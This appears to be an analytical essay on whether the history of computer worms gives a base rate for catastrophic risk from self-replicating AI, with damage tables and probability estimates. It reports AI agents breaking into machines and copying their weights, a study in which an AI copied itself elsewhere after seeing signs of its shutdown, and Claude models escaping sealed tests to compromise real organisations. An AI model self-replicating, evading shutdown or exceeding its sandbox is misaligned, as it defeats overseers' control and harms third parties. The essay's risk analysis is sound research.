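# What the history of computer worms and botnets says about the risk from self-replicating AI

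## Self-spreading malware, replicating AI and the argument that links them

Malware is software written to act on a computer against its owner's interests. Some malware copies itself from one machine to the next, and has done so since the 1980s. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), individual hackers regularly released self-copying malware between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. More recently, researchers have shown in laboratory tests that AI systems can also set up working copies of themselves on other computers. People who work on security and AI disagree about how much the older history tells us about the newer danger. Some regard a self-copying AI as one more worm, while others want governments to ban it.

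### Worms, viruses and botnets

A virus attaches itself to another file or program and spreads when people run or share that file. A worm needs no host file and sends copies of itself over a network, often without the users of the receiving machines doing anything. Gizmodo distinguishes the two by the user's role, since a virus depends on somebody being tricked into opening an infected file and a worm gets in through security flaws. In practice the distinction is less clear. Halstead and Righetti count as worms the early email programs that needed a recipient to open an attachment before mailing themselves to everyone in the address book. They define a worm as malware whose author does not have to break into each machine separately.

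A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from whoever controls the malware. Attackers use botnets to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it fails. "Worm" and "virus" describe how malware spreads, while "botnet" describes the machines the attacker then controls, so a worm can also build a botnet. A person can keep directing a botnet after releasing the malware, whereas a simple worm follows the instructions in its code without further direction.

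A worm needs an exploit to enter a machine without the user's help. An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to gain access. The software's maker can fix the flaw with an update, called a patch, and the exploit then fails on every machine with the patch installed. Halstead and Righetti call the most powerful kind an "elite exploit". It requires no click from the user, lets an attacker run any code remotely with an administrator's rights or higher, and works on more than ten million systems.

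Malware's payload is whatever it does on a machine besides spreading, such as encrypting files for ransom or wiping a disk. A worm can spread very well with almost no payload. The Melissa worm of 1999 caused harm by clogging networks, without damaging the data on infected machines.

### What an AI system has to copy

An ordinary worm is a small, self-contained program. An AI system built on a large language model has more parts. The model's weights are a file of learned numbers, typically gigabytes in size. Separate software loads the weights and runs the model to produce answers or actions, a process called inference. Additional code and prompts, called the harness or scaffolding, let the model enter commands, read the results and choose its next step. The system needs a machine with enough memory and processing power, which for larger models usually means one with specialised chips (GPUs).

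Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, give a working definition. An AI system replicates when it creates, by itself, a running and separate copy with the same functions on a device to which it has access. Their test at Fudan University in Shanghai broke the task into four steps:

1. log in to the target device;
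2. transfer the weights and the code;
3. install and start the model;
4. start the agent software, so that the copy can take instructions and act on them.

Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, and 11 got through all four at least once in ten attempts. The copy has to be separate, meaning that it keeps running if the original goes down. This excludes systems whose model sits on a company's servers. If OpenAI switched off the server behind such a system, the original and its "copy" would both stop. So the researchers mainly tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

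Their definition assumes access to the target. A worm has to break in, and in May 2026 Palisade Research published tests in which AI agents did that too. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the agents found a flaw in a web application, stole login details, moved a weight file of about 119 gigabytes to the new machine and started a model there that could attack the next one. The success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and had aimed them at deliberately vulnerable machines, so the result concerns their ability to replicate, not their inclination to do so. Agents built on Claude and GPT also have no access to their own weights, and The Decoder explains that they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Only the open-weight models in the study copied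 themselves.

An agent needs more than this to survive outside a laboratory. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also covers whether an agent can extract its own weights from a controlled environment and obtain the money or computing power it needs.

Replicating AI and malware overlap but are not the same thing. An AI system that earned money and rented a server for its copy would replicate without breaking into anything. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere described a prototype that is both a replicating AI and a worm. It carries a language model small enough to run on a single GPU. According to CleverHans, a research group behind the work, infected machines too weak to run the model send their queries to infected machines that can. Halstead and Righetti leave such programs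 out of their estimates, which cover worms that people might write with AI's help and that cannot rework their own code after release.

### The argument in premises

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to judge a new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. An insurer who knows only that a new customer is nineteen years old can start from the share of nineteen-year-old drivers who had an accident last year. If the insurer then learns that the customer delivers parcels at night, it would want the figure for night couriers, which may be quite different. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on the choice of class, and philosophers call the difficulty of making that choice the "reference class problem".

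Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Self-copying programs have spread widely for decades, some of them to millions of machines.
2. None of them caused civilizational harm, meaning damage that ends or lastingly cripples organised society.
3. An AI system that copies itself from machine to machine is another self-copying program.
4. A new member of a class carries roughly the risk that earlier members carried, unless someone can show a difference that matters.
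5. The risk of civilizational harm from replicating AI is therefore low, unless someone can show such a difference.

The first two premises are historical claims that hardly anyone disputes. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of NotPetya, plausibly the most expensive cyberattack so far, at about $10 billion, a large loss but far short of societal collapse. The third premise is an accurate description, at least of an AI that spreads by breaking into computers. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which places the burden of proof on the people who are worried. They have to show that an AI system's ability to reason, which a worm lacks, changes how far the copies get, how long they last or what they do to the world.

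The conclusion does not rule out that replicating AI could cause damage on the scale of NotPetya, even repeatedly. It also does not apply to dangers from AI that do not involve copying.

### Who makes the argument

Writers imply this argument more often than they state it. The security researcher Chris Rohlf comes closest to stating it in *AI Replication* (2024). He complains that people who fear runaway AI rarely look at similar autonomous systems and what constrained them, and he offers internet worms as the "prior art". He writes that worms once reached a double-digit percentage of internet hosts within hours, then became uncommon as software grew harder to exploit and attackers came to prefer stealth. He adds that they are still possible.

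Rohlf judges autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He bases this on what an AI system would need and could not get in October 2024, rather than on a rate calculated from this history. Such a system would need computing power, storage and memory, which it could buy with money from honest work or crime, or take by breaking into other people's machines. Rohlf thought honest work might well keep copies running but would probably not pay for training new models. To break in, an AI would have to find and exploit flaws in remote systems it could not study from the inside, which no model at the time could do reliably. He expected well-built sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run AI agents, to contain the remaining risk. He also expected AI to help defenders considerably more than attackers.

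This reasoning holds only as long as models lack the necessary abilities, and some of those abilities have since appeared. Halstead and Righetti report that models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Palisade's agents broke into their targets, though the targets were easy ones. Rohlf's forecast was reasonable for its date, but it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. An argument from the track record of worms depends less on what the latest model can do, so it is worth stating separately, although Rohlf never quite did so.

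Other sceptics make the comparison in passing. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that Palisade had shown "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, called the mechanism "very familiar" to anyone who has studied malware. In the technology press, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the threat as "less novel than it seems". None of the three states the second premise or quantifies the risk, so readers have to recall for themselves that worms did damage but did not bring anything down.

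Watkins also finds reassurance in the fact that a full language model, unlike a small worm, is enormous and needs powerful hardware, which makes copying it a different task. He may well be right, but this argument relies on a difference between AI and malware, whereas the historical argument relies on a similarity. A sceptic can hold both views, but anyone who relies on the differences that make AI look safer also has to count the ones that make it look more dangerous.

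The comparison with worms can also serve as a warning. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers used the phrase "AI worms" when they cautioned that small models might be months away from cloning themselves across smart televisions and ovens. They argued that such agents would be hard to control because there would be "no centralized point to shut off", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

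### The case for a separate class

Several international statements name self-replication as a red line, something AI systems must never do. Scientists from China and the West who met in Beijing in March 2024 put it first on their list. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and assist with it. They took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line, along with breaking into computer systems. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign with more than 300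 prominent signatories, also used self-replication as an example. The campaign itself endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to diplomats and scientists. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call discusses worms, or why decades of self-copying programs should not count as a precedent.

Other researchers have given reasons, most often AI's ability to plan. David Lie told Scientific American that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while the Toronto worm "can learn". CleverHans likewise calls the combination of problem-solving and self-replication a fundamentally new threat.

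Replicating AI also differs from worms in its goals. Pan and colleagues constructed a scenario in which an AI system working on an unrelated task came across signs that humans meant to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself elsewhere without being instructed to. Ordinary worms don't infer that someone is about to delete them. However, the scenario was artificial, and a few successful runs are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would behave this way.

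The remaining reason is that an AI system with its own income could buy the machines it runs on. Ransomware also makes money, but people collect it and decide how to spend it.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, defends the red line on somewhat different grounds. He accepts that current systems cannot yet replicate at full scale on the internet and that replication may not be what kills us. He worries that self-improvement is only a little way beyond replication. If so, the record of worms is irrelevant, because no worm was a step towards anything more capable than itself.

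A September 2025 paper, which Live Science also describes, argues that the ability to copy itself does not make an AI system dangerous, and that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools or networks matter far more. This weakens both the case for a red line at copying alone and the historical argument, which puts worms and replicating AI in one class because both copy themselves. If danger depends mostly on other traits, that class may be a poor source for a base rate.

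Whether the history of malware applies to self-replicating AI has to be judged separately for spread, removal, adaptation, damage and money. To spread, an AI system must move gigabytes of data and find capable hardware, while a worm moves very little data and can run almost anywhere. Defenders have cleaned up or disconnected infected machines before, and an AI system might make that harder. Adaptation is what a program can do once its original way in has closed. Damage has to be considered together with goals, because the harm malware does depends on its payload and on what the people behind it want, and an AI system might pursue aims of its own. Money could let copies pay for machines that they would otherwise have to steal.

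## What self-spreading malware did from 1988 to 2026

The historical argument starts from the facts that worms have spread widely and have never crippled a society. The numbers behind these facts vary greatly in quality, because researchers measured some outbreaks closely while other figures began as guesses. The table covers the best-known cases. Halstead and Righetti collected most of the machine counts, and "claimed" marks a damage figure published without a method that others could check.

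| Year | Name | Machines infected | How it spread | Payload | Damage | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Morris worm | About 6,000 | Flaws in Unix network programs, weak passwords | None | $100,000 to $10 million | Guesswork for both figures |
| 2000 | ILOVEYOU | About 50 million | Email attachment | Corrupted documents | Over $800 million claimed | Damage unverifiable |
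| 2001 | Code Red | About 360,000 | Flaw in Windows web servers | Defaced websites, flooded others with traffic | Over $800 million claimed | Good count, damage unverifiable |
| 2003 | SQL Slammer | At least 75,000 | Flaw in Microsoft database software | None | Over $800 million claimed | Good count, damage unverifiable |
| 2003 | SoBig | One million to tens of millions | Email attachment | Sent spam | $65 billion claimed | Unverifiable |
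| 2004 | MyDoom | About 500,000 | Email attachment | Built a botnet | $67 billion claimed | Unverifiable |
| 2008 | Conficker | About 10 million | Flaw in Windows | Built a botnet, hardly used | Over $800 million claimed | Damage unverifiable |
| 2010 | Stuxnet | About 100,000 | USB drives, flaws in Windows | Sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | $2.9 billion claimed | No traceable source for the damage |
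| 2016 | Mirai | About 600,000 | Factory passwords on cameras and routers | Flooded websites with traffic | No sound total | Good count |
| 2017 | WannaCry | About 230,000 | Flaw in Windows | Encrypted files for ransom | $1 billion to $4 billion | Rough inference |
| 2017 | NotPetya | About 670,000 | Ukrainian accounting software, then a flaw in Windows | Made disks unreadable | About $10 billion | One detailed study, weak count |
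| 2025–26 | Shai-Hulud and variants | Unknown | Stolen or hijacked access to software publishing | Stole passwords and keys | Unknown | Counts cover software packages only |

### From the Morris worm to NotPetya

Robert Tappan Morris, then a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm in 1988, apparently to measure the size of the internet. It destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting machines until they were too slow to use. The usual count of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess that about 60,000 computers were online and that perhaps a tenth of them had caught the worm. In the post *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, the consultancy Forrester says the outbreak helped show that the internet needed security norms and laws. A tenth of the internet would be a very large share by later standards, but in 1988 the network mostly connected universities and research laboratories,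 and little outside them depended on it.

The next generation of worms spread by email and reached ordinary offices and homes. In 2000, ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million machines within ten days. It corrupted documents beyond recovery and sent passwords to its author, and a later variant wiped the whole disk. Halstead and Righetti cite one estimate that writing ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks.

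Code Red and SQL Slammer spread without any action by users. Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and all the damage it did came from the traffic it created. It infected only about 75,000 machines because few computers ran the flawed database software. Conficker infected far more, about ten million. Its makers, a Ukrainian criminal group, never used the botnet for a major attack, apparently because they feared prosecution.

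The number of machines Stuxnet infected is a poor guide to the harm it did. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers in 2010, most in Iran. The payload did nothing on nearly all of them, because it activated only when it found the Siemens control equipment that ran centrifuges at the Natanz nuclear plant. It caused physical damage there. Halstead and Righetti judge the economic cost relatively small and say the political effects may have mattered more.

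Mirai spread in 2016 through cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory passwords. Researchers who tracked it estimated that it peaked at about 600,000 devices. That October, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that handled address lookups for many large websites. Twitter, Netflix and other sites became hard to reach for hours in parts of the United States.

Device botnets have grown since. In late 2025 the network company Cloudflare estimated that the Aisuru botnet contained between one and four million devices. According to the security journalist Brian Krebs, a related botnet, Kimwolf, had taken over about two million devices by January 2026, many of them Android TV boxes. Botnet estimates typically have ranges as wide as Aisuru's because outsiders mostly see internet addresses. Several devices can share one address, and a single device can use several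 over time.

The two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did the most economic damage. Both used attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency shortly before. WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours before a researcher found a way to stop it. Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine. It got into the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in the firm's Ukrainian operation, and also hit companies in Russia.

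### The seventeen worms in Johansmeyer's dataset

Famous cases make a poor sample, since people remember the outbreaks that did something striking. Halstead and Righetti therefore use a list published in 2024 by Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economics of cyber catastrophes. An attack is on the list if it affected a "significant" number of companies and some public source put the damage above $800 million. Johansmeyer did not define "significant" exactly, but more than 25 companies would certainly count, and more than ten plausibly would.

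The list covers 21 attacks from 1998 to 2023, and Halstead and Righetti count 17 of them as major worm attacks. They exclude Stuxnet because they could not trace the dataset's $2.9 billion figure for it. The Morris worm predates the list, and Mirai is not among the 17.

Four of the 17 damaged data on the machines they infected: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. Even four may be too many, because SirCam, a 2001 email worm that could delete every file on a computer under certain conditions, had a bug that disabled at least part of its payload. The other 13 did harm less directly, by clogging networks, switching off antivirus software or adding machines to botnets.

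Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared between 1999 and 2004. The Storm Worm followed in 2007 and Conficker in 2008, and the list then has nothing until WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the decline is real and attribute it to better security, mainly email filtering and automatic updates. They call the dataset weak evidence of the decline, and it may be weaker than they acknowledge.

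Their argument depends on the errors in the damage figures staying roughly constant over time, but their own appendix contains evidence that the errors changed. Many of the largest early figures originated with Mi2g, a computer security firm with a secret method and, its critics argued, a commercial interest in headlines. Mi2g's figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while an annual survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found 1.6-fold growth. The list includes only worms with a damage claim above $800 million, so a firm that made such claims freely in those years would have put more worms on it.

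The infection counts, which do not depend on Mi2g, also show a decline. Six of the listed worms infected at least a million machines between 2000 and 2003, two more did so in 2007 and 2008, and both of the 2017 worms fell far short of that. So the fall in large outbreaks after 2005 was probably real, though its size is unknown.

### Why the damage figures are weak

The dataset's largest entries are $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom. The MyDoom figure is odd because the worm infected about 500,000 machines, which implies roughly $134,000 per machine. MyDoom mainly slowed computers down and used them to flood a few companies' websites. NotPetya made whole disks unreadable inside some of the world's largest firms, yet Halstead and Righetti put its cost at about $17,000 per machine. MyDoom also congested networks, so some of its cost must have fallen on people whose computers never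 caught it, but that hardly explains an eightfold gap.

Johansmeyer also doubts the numbers. Most come from news sites, company blogs and consultancies, with almost no explanation of method, and many appear to be copied from one another. Where estimates differ, he uses the higher one. This suits his aim, which is partly to show that cyber risk is lower than many people argue even if one accepts the high estimates, but it makes the dataset a poor source for what a typical worm cost.

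Damage estimates for the same malware differ widely. At a US House of Representatives hearing in November 2003, estimates of SoBig's damage ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Melissa, one of the dataset's sources gives more than $1 billion, while its author's plea agreement mentions more than $80 million. To check the total, Halstead and Righetti apply the growth from the Computer Security Institute survey to the dataset's 1999 figure, which puts damage in 2003 at about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. They would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

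If anything, these errors favour sceptics of AI risk. The $67 billion figure for MyDoom makes past worms look more destructive than the evidence supports.

### What a sound estimate takes

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's total cost and explains its method. Crosignani and co-authors (2023) first searched company filings with the US financial regulator, newspaper reports and a book on the attack for firms that the worm hit directly. They identified eight outside Ukraine and Russia, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, which together reported $1.8 billion in lost or delayed revenue and repair costs.

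The damage to companies that never had the worm on their computers was harder to estimate. Crosignani and co-authors identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms. They compared the change in each group's profits with the change at unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of whatever happened to the whole industry that year, as long as profits at the affected and unaffected companies would otherwise have moved together. They found no significant effect on suppliers. Among customers, profit relative to assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, which they conservatively convert into $7.3 billion. Four-fifths of the measured cost therefore fell on firms that NotPetya had not infected.

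The sum is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. It could be too high, because a customer who cannot buy from one firm often buys from a rival, whose gain offsets some of the loss. Some sales were also only delayed. The German company Beiersdorf, for example, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next. The sum could also be too low, because the study leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. When Halstead and Righetti adjust for the missing infections and for Ukraine's lower incomes, they get roughly $17 billion.

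Halstead and Righetti also worked from the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate that the country had lost 0.5% of GDP. They spread that loss over an estimated 500,000 Ukrainian infections and scaled the cost per machine to incomes elsewhere, which gave a world total of only $2.6 billion. They trust this figure less, with good reason. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time, and the infection count comes from one anonymous expert who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Halstead and Righetti settle on a figure of the order of $10 billion. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the true figure could plausibly be $4 billion or $20 billion.

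There is no comparable study of WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti estimate an upper limit of about $4 billion by applying NotPetya's cost per machine to WannaCry's 230,000 infections. The true figure is probably lower, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Their other estimate, about $1 billion, is based on a finding that the worm cost English hospitals £6 million. But the British health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million, and if the world economy had suffered in proportion to that, the total would be $68 billion. Halstead and Righetti do not believe the $68 billion figure, and they have little confidence in the $1 billion estimate either.

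These rough estimates make both worms more expensive than the other large cyberattacks that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed in 2020. The most expensive of those was the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, at $760 million.

### Worms in software registries

Judging by Johansmeyer's list, which ends in 2023, worms had nearly died out. They came back in September 2025, in a part of the software world that earlier worms had rarely infected.

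JavaScript programmers download shared code packages from a public registry named npm. A package can run a script on the programmer's machine during installation, and the worm Shai-Hulud hides in such a script. It searches the machine for passwords and access keys. If it finds keys for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the other packages those keys control, then spreads the same way from the machines of everyone who installs them. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes a loop that needs no further action from the attacker after the first break-in.

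The first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm compromised about 180 npm packages, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). A second wave followed between 21 and 23 November 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the new version ran before installation finished, which exposed more machines, and published the secrets it stole on GitHub, where programmers store code. CyberScoop reported almost 500 affected packages and more than 26,000 exposed GitHub repositories in less than a day.

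The attacks became more frequent in 2026. On 11 May, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a popular family of packages, and spread from there to packages linked to the companies Mistral AI and UiPath. The network company Akamai recorded that the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, notes that the attackers got in without a stolen password. Their packages carried valid certificates of origin, which no malicious code on npm had done before. On 19 May they published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. Unit 42 attributes both May waves to a group called TeamPCP, but because the code is public, any competent attacker could now run a copy.

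In August a variant called ChainDrop got into more than 400 packages that together had two billion installs a month (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). The security company Aikido counted at least 868 (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). In September an old Shai-Hulud payload reappeared in four new package releases after a gap of 111 days (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

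In a more destructive attack in October, the worm got into the official package of the software company Tensorlake with a trigger that could destroy files. Cancelling a stolen key, which most victims would do first, was enough to set it off. Antipov (2026) described the case on a Russian security news site in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*.

These numbers can't be compared with the 50 million figure for ILOVEYOU, because they count packages and repositories, and one infected package may reach thousands of machines or hardly any. The two billion installs are the normal monthly downloads of those packages by people and automated systems, including repeat downloads by the same machine. Downloads of infected versions must be far fewer. There is also no sound estimate of the damage, because the harm from stolen keys comes later, in break-ins that may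 never be traced back to the worm.

Even so, the decline after 2005 was in worms that spread through email and flaws in Windows, not in worms of every kind. Trent writes that registry worms went from novel to ordinary in 2026. That is one blogger's judgement, but the list of waves supports it.

### AI in worms outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no worm in the wild appears to have been confirmed to use an AI model to choose its actions. The Toronto prototype that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) presented in June in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* never left an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's October warning about AI worms also drew on a demonstration. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had a program split itself among 15 Android TV boxes, using a little computing power from each. Mousicos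 credits Anthropic with identifying the threat first, although the Toronto paper had appeared four months earlier.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 came closer. One was an experiment in which Anthropic ran three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and had them convert the same program into another programming language, with conflicting goals. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*.

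The other incident involved real victims. During security tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off, Claude models reached the open internet and compromised three organisations. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed. The model chose to put the malware where strangers would run it, but the article does not describe the malware as spreading further by itself.

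The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such worm exists. An investigator who cleans an infected machine can see which commands ran, but may not be able to tell whether a script, a person or a model picked them.

### What the record establishes

Self-spreading malware has often infected a million or more machines. Eight of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset did, and device botnets have since. Severe economic loss is much rarer. Only WannaCry and NotPetya have loss estimates of $1 billion or more based on calculations that others can check, and NotPetya's estimated $10 billion was about 0.01% of world economic output in 2017.

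Self-spreading malware has never caused civilizational harm. The nearest thing to a test of whether it could was NotPetya, which struck Ukraine in June 2017. A senior official in the president's administration said that about a tenth of all the country's computers, in government, companies and homes, failed that day, and that around half of those were beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti rightly treat such official figures with caution. If the figures are even roughly correct, a country of more than 40 million people permanently lost about one in twenty of its computers in a day, during a war, and continued to function.

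## Turning the record into a probability

The lack of any catastrophe in this record is evidence that the risk is low. Any numerical estimate of that risk depends heavily on the assumptions used.

### What no catastrophes in n cases implies

The usual starting point is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century. It treats every case as a trial with the same unknown chance p of catastrophe. It starts by giving equal weight to all values of p from 0 to 1. Each trial without a catastrophe shifts weight from high values to low ones, and after n such trials the average value of p is 1/(n + 2).

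The rule gives a probability of 1/19, or about 5%, for the next major worm, based on the 17 major worms in Johansmeyer's dataset. Using the 38 years from 1988 to 2026 instead gives 1/40, or 2.5%, for the next year.

These are best guesses. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which a clean record over n cases would have had only a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives about 16% per major worm and 7.6% per year.

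| What counts as a case | Cases without catastrophe | Estimate for the next case | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major worm that built a botnet | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Major worm | 17 | 5% | 16% |
| Year since the Morris worm | 38 | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Malware sample (round number for illustration) | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |

The estimated probability depends on what we count. A sceptic who counts malware samples can put the chance that the next one ends civilisation at one in a million, while someone who counts major worms gets one in nineteen from the same history, which is more than 50,000 times higher.

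The figures conflict less when converted to a yearly risk. A million samples in 38 years is about 26,000 a year, and at one in a million each they add up to 2.6% a year. Seventeen major worms in 38 years, at 5% each, come to 2.4%. The figures conflict again when someone applies a per-case risk to replicating AI, because they have to decide which kind of case an AI outbreak resembles. Most malware samples are minor variants that hardly spread, so the one-in-a-million figure is of little use for an AI system that has already copied itself across thousands of machines.

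Even the yearly figure depends more on the rule than on the history of worms. Laplace's rule gives all values of p equal weight at the start, so before the Morris worm it put the chance of catastrophe in the first year at 50%. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and roughly halves the results, to 2.8% per major worm and 1.3% per year. Laplace's rule also implies a 43% chance that malware will cripple civilisation within the next thirty years. Few security researchers would accept that figure, because they know a good deal about how worms work and why they stop, and the rule uses none of that knowledge.

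Both calculations also assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful. Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared within six years and mostly exploited the same weaknesses in email and Windows, so the full set amounts to fewer than 17 separate tests.

A base rate is more informative when the event has happened. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, WannaCry and NotPetya. From these they estimate that the chance of such a worm is about 13% a year and that average damage is on the order of $1 billion a year. But both worms used code from the same leak and appeared within about two months of it. If the leak is counted as the event, the rate is half as high.

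### Which past cases are relevant

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that treat it as a reasonable degree of belief, and not only those that define it as a frequency. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, "5%" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that it is a major worm".

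An insurer with a million drivers can use statistics to test which groupings forecast accidents well. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions made together, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Replicating AI is an individual case because there is no set of past releases on which to test groupings.

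Worms are the obvious reference class for self-replicating AI because they also copy themselves from machine to machine, the trait the argument depends on. But an AI system differs from a worm in nearly every other way, including its size and its ability to choose what to do next.

Worms with human operators are a closer match to self-replicating AI, because someone who runs a botnet can respond when defenders close a route, much as a planning AI might. Three of the 17 major worms built botnets (MyDoom, the Storm Worm and Conficker). None caused a catastrophe, but with only three cases the upper bound on the probability is 63%, which rules out little. Adding the device botnets Mirai, Aisuru and Kimwolf lowers the estimate from 20% to 12.5%. Narrowing a class to cases that resemble the new one usually makes the estimate less certain, because fewer cases remain.

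Organised hacking groups are probably the best reference class for a sceptic. They can plan, adapt and earn money, the abilities that supposedly set replicating AI apart from worms. They have done so for decades without crippling a society, and they have not come close to crippling one through the electricity grid, a common target in disaster scenarios. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in losses. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of the largest grid cyberattack on record.

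However, the absence of catastrophes caused by hacking groups can reflect restraint as well as inability. Halstead and Righetti found no case of a state releasing a worm to cause destruction worldwide, although the leading states could very likely have done so throughout the period. They point out that states risk diplomatic trouble and damage to their own or their allies' systems, and that criminals risk prison. An AI system might have no such reasons to hold back. Its copies might also outnumber the few hundred groups now operating at a high level, since a hacking group can't quickly double its skilled staff.

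Invasive species are a reference class with a higher rate of serious harm. They reproduce without anyone directing them, and they adapt. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a "tens rule", by which about one introduced species in ten establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found much higher shares for some groups of animals. One invader, the brown tree snake, wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds. But a self-replicating AI would face people who can patch vulnerable computers and who maintain the electricity and hardware it depends on. The comparison shows that replicators can do lasting harm in an environment without defences, but it is weak evidence about an environment where people are trying to remove them.

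No reference class matches self-replicating AI in every respect that matters. Worms provide evidence about spread and removal, while hacking groups provide evidence about what motivated, intelligent attackers can achieve. A single rate from either class leaves out most of the evidence from the other.

### How the largest losses behave

The arithmetic so far treats catastrophe as something that either happens or does not. Damage also comes in sizes, and smaller losses carry some information about larger ones. Most cyber losses are modest, but a few are so large that they make up much of the total. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed and often describe it with a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution. For a major worm, starting from the $800 million threshold in Johansmeyer's dataset, the formula would be:

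P(damage > x) = (x / $0.8 billion)^(−a)

The number a is the tail index. At a = 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, while at a = 0.6 it is still a quarter as likely.

| Damage exceeds | Probability at a = 1 | Probability at a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8% | 22% |
| $100 billion | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | 1.4% |
| $10 trillion | 0.008% | 0.35% |

A modest drop in a, from 1 to 0.6, makes a $100 billion worm seven times more likely and a $10 trillion worm more than forty times more likely. The worm record is little help in choosing between the two values, because the chance that none of 17 major worms passed $100 billion would be 87% if a were 1 and still 38% if a were 0.6. The dataset's damage figures are also too unreliable to fit a curve to, so estimates of the tail have to come from data on other kinds of cyber loss.

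Most of those estimates put the tail index, a, below 1. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports values between 0.6 and 0.7 from two earlier studies of cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of more than 132,000 incidents from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 had both a loss figure and the company details that the analysis needed. Its results also mostly pointed to a tail index below 1. Because companies prefer to keep such incidents quiet, the cases with known losses may not be typical. Each loss is also that of a single company, whereas a worm's damage is the total across many victims.

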